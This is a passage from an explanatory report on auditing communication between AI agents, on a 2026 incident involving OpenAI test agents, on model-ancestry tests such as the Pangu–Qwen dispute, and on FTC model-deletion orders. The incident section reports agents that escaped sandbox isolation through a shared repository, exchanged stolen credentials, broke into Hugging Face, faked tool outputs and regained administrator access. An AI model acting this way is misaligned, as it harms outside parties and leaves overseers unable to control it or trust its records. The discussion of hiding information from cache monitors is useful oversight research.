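LatentMAS gave a very different result on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could read the whole question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the correct cache or a cache from another problem. Across seven such comparisons with Qwen3 models, matching the cache to the question had a smaller effect than the 2.8 points that Cheng and colleagues took from LatentMAS's own claim. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal cache there, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. A concurrent audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), also concluded that overall accuracy does not show what a message contributed.

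An auditor who only switches the channel off could therefore mistake a general disruption for the effect of losing information. Swapping in the message from a different question avoids that error, but it shows only that a message influenced the answer. It also works best when the auditor can prepare questions in advance.

### Logging and decoding the numbers

An operator who logs the caches can repeat such swaps after an incident. For the 36-layer model described earlier, the cache for a 1,000-token message holds about 74 million numbers, or 147 megabytes at two bytes each. The log is useful only if nobody has altered the cache on the way. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) found that earlier papers on this kind of communication mostly covered capability and efficiency, with little on tampering. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks if somebody changes the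 cache. An intact watermark would show that the message arrived unchanged, but it wouldn't help an operator interpret the message.

LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent writes a readable text from the same context as its hidden message. Only the hidden message goes to the next agent. In one failed case, the refiner mistakenly added the price of a toy car to the price of a doll in its text, and the solver's final answer was $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. But the model generates the text separately rather than translating the hidden message. The text and the hidden message may both be wrong simply because the problem is hard, and the hidden message could contain something that the text leaves out.

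Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model, the reader, to answer set questions from the cache itself. Suppose an agent studies a private log, states in a message that server A failed, and passes its cache to another agent. The reader predicts from the cache which server failed, and the system raises an alarm if too many such predictions disagree with the message. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of honest messages would trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the system caught 93.1% of the messages they had substituted.

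They tested this only on artificial exchanges between copies of Qwen3-4B, and the 5% rate holds only if later messages resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If substituted messages were rare, most alarms would be false, as with the scanners for agent skills.

The reader also cannot tell some caches apart, as Wang and colleagues prove mathematically. It works from a compressed version, and different caches can compress to the same numbers. If it kept only the sum of two numbers, for example, it could not tell (3, 5) from (4, 4). A sender could hide information in such differences, and the receiving model might still use it because it gets the full cache.

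## OpenAI's agents and the tools they left for one another in 2026

The agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 exchanged ordinary text and files rather than caches. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but the agents could all write to one shared service, and about 1,200 of them used it to pass on advice, programs and stolen credentials. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

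Two accounts of the incident appeared in August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report based on its own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

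### A message board in a package repository

OpenAI trains and tests agents in *sandboxes*, environments designed to keep an agent away from the internet and from the company's other systems. Agents in a sandbox still need software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. It gave many agents, each in a separate sandbox, the same login to this repository.

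On 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one and added their own. The shared login allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this well before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the repository. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They replaced the repository with a fresh copy without the old messages and stopped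 giving new agents the shared login. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can attack software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

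On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the new repository and found that it could create folders there, so it created one with a request for help as its name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues.

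### What the agents passed on

Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the messages by content. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents shared information or ideas in 37,386 messages and asked a question or made a request in 19,261. They also sent at least 5,161 files, which they cut into nearly a million pieces because a folder name can hold only a little text. Many of the files were compressed archives, and others were Python or JavaScript programs. Neither account reports that agents copied or exchanged model weights.

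Some of this material outlasted the agents that made it. The agent that started the July board sent its research notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

Credentials spread in the same way. On 10 July an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next day agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems and posted those too. Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. But an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, used one of the production credentials from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

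During the incident, agents got past restrictions on network access and on the recording of their actions. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, but said that other models, applications and packages were unaffected.

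After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, which led hundreds of others to abandon their previous work and join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show which model was more likely to join, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI started with each.

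The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most were looking for information about the program that would score them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, an AI analysis classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

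### Separate sandboxes, connected results

An engineer who inspected the sandboxes one at a time would have seen separate machines with separate files, because the agents were connected through the repository outside them. OpenAI withdrew the shared login in early July, but this did not isolate the agents from one another because they could still write to the repository.

Isolation matters here because ExploitGym is designed to measure what one agent can do. On 9 July an agent urged another to try a risky experiment that might restart the second agent's machine and show the others how restarts worked. The second agent announced the experiment on the board but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Other agents recruited peers close to the end of their computing budgets and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for information. Such requests could lower an agent's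 score, and borrowed work could raise it.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents had also replaced the repository's stored copy of a trusted test program with a version they controlled, under the original name. It found no evidence that any test had run the substitute. Anyone who requested the program by name could have received the agents' version, but comparing its hash with the original's would have exposed the swap.

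### Tracing messages to agents

A shared login makes it harder to tell which agent did what. If 500 agents use the same login and one of them writes a file at 14:05, the access log records the login but not the agent. This applied to the notes of May and June, but OpenAI does not say that it hindered the investigation. The company had withdrawn the login from new work before the July board began.

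The July board had a similar weakness, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. An agent then proposed cryptographic signatures, in which each agent signs its messages with a private key and publishes a matching public key that others can use to check them. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. A valid signature proved that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but there was no proof of who had first claimed the name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

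Investigators could identify a message's author better than the agents could because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues traced messages by finding where in the transcripts an agent had written them. At first they had only about 285 transcripts and were not sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. OpenAI later gave them a fuller set of about 1,300, and they could then trace virtually any message to its author. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

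At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' setup was visible in the same transcripts. The researchers could not rule out subtler fakes, but they found no agent that had managed to delete or edit its record afterwards.

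OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues, who describe their transcripts as the kind of record that a grader would have used. Neither document explains the difference. OpenAI may mean a separate set of logs, or it may mean that no agent altered an entry after the system recorded it.

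### Connecting two investigations

Hugging Face could see the attack but not the transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions and said most had failed. The company said such attacks increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", because agents can quickly replace one failed attempt with another.

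A file's purpose did not show whether it was safe. OpenAI reports that agents copied a private archive of test material into a public dataset on Hugging Face and stored results from the attack in other public datasets. Benchmark files and results from the attack were therefore in the same kind of repository on the same site.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also revised its account, changing its description of the datasets and, on 30 July, correcting what it had said about third parties. According to the corrected timeline, the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test. Readers who saw only the benchmark's name could have blamed the wrong organisation.

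OpenAI took several days to recognise its own agents as the source of the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's repository. On 20 July responders found that files the agents had stored on an outside service contained Hugging Face credentials used to spread the attack, which helped to identify its source. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's repository.

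### Leftover keys and an incomplete clean-up

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but the agents' files stayed in OpenAI's repository. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material there, along with code for turning it into a new administrator login, and used it to regain the access that earlier agents had held. They could do this without knowing the earlier agents or running at the same time. These later agents ran on a third model, also internal, that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack, so nobody had looked for the material and it was still there.

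OpenAI then removed the agents' access, their files and the models in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Replaced the overloaded repository and withdrew the shared login from new work |
| 19–20 July | Stopped ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and began to rebuild the affected servers, database and storage |
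| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had found since the earlier shutdown |

The 311 repositories were sections of Artifactory, which OpenAI later removed from this research environment. Rebuilding the machines was safer than deleting only the suspicious files, because agents with administrator access could have left changes that nobody recognised.

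A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights from a particular point in training. The last checkpoint was found six days after staff had reported the model family shut down. They had missed it, and it was seldom used. Many parent records are missing from public model repositories, but this delay happened inside one company that had made all the models itself. OpenAI moved the main model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. It also stopped the derivative models, because a model made from the research model could have kept its behaviour.

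### How the behaviour entered training

Clearing the repository could not remove what the research model had already learned. OpenAI trained the model partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Some of this training happened while the earlier message board existed.

Reinforcement learning can reward cheating if the score depends only on the result. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. The next version of the model was more likely to try something similar.

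OpenAI found that training had also reinforced unofficial collaboration. The company trains some models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes they extended this behaviour to other channels. For example, an agent might write a note to itself in a shared location, and a second agent would find the note and infer that it could communicate there too. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. The model learned this from rewards for its own actions, not through subliminal learning.

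OpenAI considers it likely that this training made it easier for agents to think of the July message board. The timing fits, since agents running the research model set up a new board two days after the company erased the old one. But the evidence comes from looking back through training records, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without a message board. The agent that started the July board had explored the repository for hours before it thought of asking for help. An impossible task and a shared repository might have led some agents to the same idea without the earlier training. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

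### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the notes from May, the regained access on 19 July, the clean-up or the planned remedies. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but the counts of repositories and accounts come from OpenAI.

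The researchers could not run the research model to test explanations because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The researchers' copy of the message board dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive access to the machines that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, since many were missing short stretches and some ended early.

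The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers had AI agents analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. The researchers' central findings are easier to trust than the finer details, because the messages, files and credentials left evidence in both companies' systems.

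### Remedies and later claims

Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Other organisations that run Artifactory can fix these flaws by installing the update, but they would still need to decide which of their agents may write to the same repository.

OpenAI says it now runs high-risk agents in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of computers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing services that several agents can reach. This second change addresses the weakness the message board exposed, because separating the agents' machines has little effect if they can all write to the same place.

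OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff responding to a serious alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but no outside investigator has tested this claim. The rule about pausing may matter as much as the monitors, because people at OpenAI saw the message board in both May and June and allowed the tests to continue.

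OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist instructions that arrive through unverified channels, and to test models for misaligned behaviour even if it uses them only internally or as teachers for distillation. In its early experiments, running the research models with the instructions and software of a commercial product could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The agents in the July tests had run without these safeguards. The result suggests that the safeguards help a great deal, but it comes from OpenAI's own test and does not mean that the tendency is gone from the models' weights.

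California has since brought a civil suit against OpenAI over the attack. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that prosecutors accuse the company of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those incidents public. If the alleged figures are correct, outside researchers have had no chance to examine most of the incidents.

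## The Pangu and Qwen dispute, and tests of model ancestry

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had made Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Huawei denied this the next day. OpenAI had transcripts showing which agent wrote which message, but outsiders had no such record of how Huawei trained Pangu, so they had to look for evidence in the finished model.

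Pangu Pro MoE is a *mixture of experts*. In such a model, parts of each layer exist in several versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying those parts several times and continuing the training, which is called *upcycling*. HonestAGI claimed that Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen.

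### The evidence about Pangu

The HonestAGI paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the weights that control attention, which form four tables in each layer. Three compute the queries, keys and values, and the fourth combines the results into an output. For each table, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave them four curves for each model, running from its first layer to its last. They then calculated the correlation between the corresponding curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

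For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found similar curves in models known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model upcycled from a small Qwen model.

These results make a connection plausible but don't show how often unrelated models would score as high. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days about the 0.927 figure alone, until they saw it beside the scores of unrelated pairs. Twelve models provide only a small sample of such pairs. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, so a shared training recipe might produce a high correlation even when neither model's weights come from the other.

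Two curves can also correlate strongly just because both rise. Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in each layer are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one four-layer model, and 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 in another. Their correlation is 0.99, but any two models whose weights spread more widely in later layers would give a similar result. The statistic doesn't compare individual weights in one model with their counterparts in the other.

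Zhang (2025) reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice suggests that Huawei's developers reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is weak evidence that Pangu's weights came from Qwen, because developers can train new weights with someone else's code.

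The lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir still called the matter a dispute, and neither the correlation nor the denial settles it. Huawei could provide much better evidence by letting an independent auditor examine Pangu's earliest checkpoints, because a model trained from scratch starts with random numbers, while an upcycled one would start with Qwen's weights.

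### Counting matching answers

If a company offers a model only over the internet, investigators can't examine its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model agrees with a candidate parent more often than with unrelated models. They give every model the same incomplete sentences and record only the next token. The sentences must not have an obvious continuation, because nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. The unrelated models, called controls, show how much agreement to expect by chance.

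Suppose an investigator uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The suspect gives the same next token as the candidate parent for 55% of the prompts, and the same as the closest control for 48%. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's true rate of agreement with the candidate is no higher than its rate with the control. A z-test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

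z = (0.55 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 / 1,000) ≈ 3.13

Here 0.515 is the average of the two rates, and 0.485 is 1 minus that average. If the two true rates were equal, a gap this large in the candidate's favour would have a probability of about 0.0009. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of 0.99 and a probability of 0.16, and the evidence would be too weak to support a conclusion.

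The investigator repeats the test for each control. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Holm-Bonferroni method corrects for this. It sorts the ten probabilities from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The investigator identifies the candidate as the parent only if all ten comparisons pass. In the example, the closest control gives the largest probability, 0.0009, which is below even the strictest threshold, 0.005, so all ten pass.

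The investigator can conclude that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with any of the controls, and that a lucky choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. But the suspect may not descend from the candidate. Its real parent could be an untested model with 70% agreement, and the candidate could be another descendant of that parent. The result also doesn't show which of the two models came first. The 5% limit on errors covers only chance in the choice of prompts, so the rate of false accusations could be higher.

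Nikolić and colleagues measured how often the test was right on two collections of models from Hugging Face. Collection A contains ten base models, with one to four billion weights each, and 100 fine-tunes whose uploaders had named the parent. Collection B contains smaller models: 57 base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known relation to the others. The task was to identify each derivative's parent from among all the base models in its collection. In the table, *precision* is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derivatives whose parent was correctly identified.

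| Prompts | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall on collection B rose to 82%. But using more prompts lowered the test's precision, because it also began to detect small similarities between models that were not parent and child. The figures for collection B are less certain because the researchers inferred some of the family relationships from the models' names or similar weights.

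The test also depends heavily on its controls. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on collection A and below 10% on collection B. Two coding models may agree simply because both write code, and the test can allow for this only if the controls include coding models.

When the researchers gave the test one candidate parent at a time, precision was close to 100%, but the false candidates were random models from the same collection. Real accusations usually concern two models that already look alike, so this result is weak evidence of how the test would perform in a case like Pangu's.

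### Siblings and shared training data

Two models can give similar answers because they were trained on the same text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the output test to Pythia-1.4B and a second Pythia model of the same size. The second model was trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed.

The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while the closest control agreed with Pythia-1.4B on 64.5%. By this test, one would therefore have counted as derived from the other. One of Pythia-1.4B's real fine-tunes agreed with it less often, on 77.1% of prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues took the prompts from text that both models had probably trained on, which made the test harder than in the original experiments.

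Models trained on the same teacher's outputs cause similar errors. *TokenPrint* (2026) presents another token-based fingerprint and applies it to five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The fingerprint ranked the documented base first among 33 candidates for only one of the five. The student with 14 billion weights, for example, scored slightly higher with a larger R1 student (0.47) than with its own base (0.46).

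This weakness would not show up in a benchmark of unrelated models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) sets a harder task by including siblings and more distant ancestors among the 19 possible parents of its 22 suspect models. A test that can only recognise the right family would do poorly on this task. In a licensing dispute, whether a model is a parent or a sibling may determine who owes what.

### Comparing the order of hidden units

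When both models' weights are public, investigators can run a much stronger test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *hidden units*, each of which computes one intermediate number. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models that started from separate random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but doesn't move them.

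Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this fact to test whether two models started from separate random weights. They find the best one-to-one matching between the units in a layer of one model and those in the same layer of the other, then measure how closely it preserves the original order. In a layer with four units, the order is intact if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other. For unrelated models, all 24 possible orders are equally likely, so this would happen by chance one time in 24. Layers of this kind in Llama 3.1-8B have 14,336 units, so chance would almost never preserve their order.

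The researchers combine the results from all layers into a single *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. They prove that this probability is exact if one model's training treated all its hidden units alike. This holds whatever data either model learned from, so shared training data cannot cause a false alarm. The investigator also doesn't have to trust the other developer's account of its training.

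Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, so the test can work even after heavy retraining. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. Comparing output probabilities was less reliable, because by that measure a derivative of Llama 2 differed from it more than some unrelated models did.

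A developer could hide a model's origin from the first test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which removes the order the test detects without changing the model's behavior. To address this, Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses two tables of weights connected to the same units. Any shuffle that leaves the model's answers unchanged should rearrange both tables in the same way, so the test matches each table separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual blocks of a Llama 2 fine-tune with new blocks trained from random weights. The second test's results looked like true p-values for 141 unrelated pairs, although this is not mathematically guaranteed.

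Testing one part at a time can also reveal partial copying between models with different designs. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shared some attention weights with Mistral-7B. This test suits the Pangu dispute better than a comparison of standard deviations, because Pangu and Qwen differ in design and the weights of both are public.

Even a very small p-value shows only that the two models are related. Zhu and colleagues state that their tests don't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same base model. An investigator would need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as release dates or the parent tags on Hugging Face, though those tags are often missing.

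### Traces of the order of training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a model derives from a particular training run. Language models tend to predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order of the examples is random. If a suspect model predicts a developer's later examples better than the earlier ones, its weights probably came from that developer's training run. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on all the same examples, because it would have seen them in a different order.

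The developer takes a sample of training examples, measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each one, and correlates those probabilities with the examples' positions. The correlations are usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the sample has to be large. For unrelated models, the correlation varies around zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Chance alone therefore typically produces correlations of about 0.01 with 10,000 examples, but with a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical variation and has a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

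Some texts are easier to predict than others regardless of their position, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of a similar but unrelated model, so they needed only about a tenth as much text.

The test covered 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. For three small Pythia fine-tunes it was above 10⁻⁵, but those models had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that a developer can erase the trace with enough retraining, but that doing so damages the model. The test also showed that a popular Pythia model had almost certainly trained on the version of its data with duplicates, although its makers describe it as trained on the version without them.

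The test needs the suspect model's probability for every example, which many commercial services don't provide. An investigator can estimate these probabilities from the model's answers instead. For one OLMo model, a single answer to each of three million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016. Sending so many requests takes time and money, and the provider might notice.

Sometimes an investigator has only a text and wants to know whether a particular model wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues retrain the last part of the model several times with the data in different orders, then check whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model with seven billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in about a quarter of trials. In experiments with very small models, fine-tuning the model on extra data equal to 1% of its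 original training set eliminated the method's statistical power.

All these methods require the order of the training data, which few companies publish. Alibaba could test Pangu if it kept a record of the order in which Qwen2.5-14B read its data, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could repeat the test.

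The weight test and the data-order test also detect different kinds of relationship. Suppose a developer trains two models from the same random starting weights but shuffles the data separately for each. The models should come out as related on the weight test but unrelated on the data-order test. Both results would be correct, so an investigator has to state which kind of relationship the accusation concerns.

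### Merged and disguised models

A merged model has several parents, but the output test can identify only one. If a suspect model agrees with one candidate on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with another on 54%, the p-value for the difference is about 0.33. The test therefore cannot establish that either is closer and identifies no parent, even if the suspect is an equal mixture of both. The weight tests don't have this problem. They would link the merged model to its parents, their shared base and that base's other descendants, but they would not identify the merge recipe. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested some averages of several fine-tunes, and these kept the trace of the base model's training order.

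Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for developers who aren't trying to evade it. A dishonest developer could add noise to a model's answers, or train it to choose different words on prompts like those an investigator would use. The investigator might then find no unusual agreement. A negative result from the output test is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, especially when its developer knows how the test works.

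### Distilled models and account records

Distillation is harder to detect than copying weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate random weights, so their test would show no relationship even if the teacher generated all of the student's training data.

Comparing answers doesn't solve the problem either. *TokenPrint* treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and measured how often other models agreed with it on the most likely first token of an answer. DeepSeek's own distilled students agreed 77% to 85% of the time. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models reached 86%, and InternLM reached 85%. An investigator using agreement to detect distillation would have suspected these three models at least as strongly as the known students.

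In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. It relied on records of customer accounts rather than tests of the laboratories' own models. A provider can see patterns in such records that it couldn't find by testing a finished model. Suppose 500 accounts with the same payment card send 100,000 mathematics problems in a week and ask for the full working each time. This would be good evidence that somebody was collecting material to train a model, and the payment details might identify the organisation.

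The records would not show whether that organisation trained a model on the answers, or which model. It might have wanted the answers for testing its own products or for reselling access. Outsiders also cannot check an accusation unless the provider shares its records. To connect the accounts to a particular model, an auditor would also need to find the answers in the accused laboratory's training data.

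## Orders to delete a model and everything built from it

If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, a regulator may order it to delete the model as well as the data. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. In ordinary disgorgement, an offender hands over the money it made by breaking the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has extended the idea to models. Rebecca Slaughter, then the commission's acting chair, argued that the FTC already recovered revenue from deceptively marketed products and could apply the same principle to misused data (quoted in a law firm's commentary, Weil 2021).

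An order to delete only the data has little effect on a developer once training has finished, because the weights keep what the model learned. According to the JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's journal of law and technology, Google was fined $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both companies were allowed to keep algorithms developed from the data. The FTC first required a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used illegally collected data about Facebook users. According to Mintz (2024), the consultancy had to delete any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data.

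### What three orders required

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.

The order treated models more strictly than *face embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent one face. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who gave their express consent within the 90 days, but it would have had to delete a whole model even if 99% of the users had consented. An engineer can delete one user's embedding and leave the rest, whereas a model mixes what it learned from everyone.

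The second order concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app from WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The Justice Department announced a $1.5 million penalty for collecting children's data without parental consent, and a court approved the order on 3 March 2022. The order also required the companies to delete models developed wholly or partly from the children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

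The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to delete the photos and videos, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid signed in December 2023, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) put the terms into force the following February.

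| | Everalbum (2021) | WW/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
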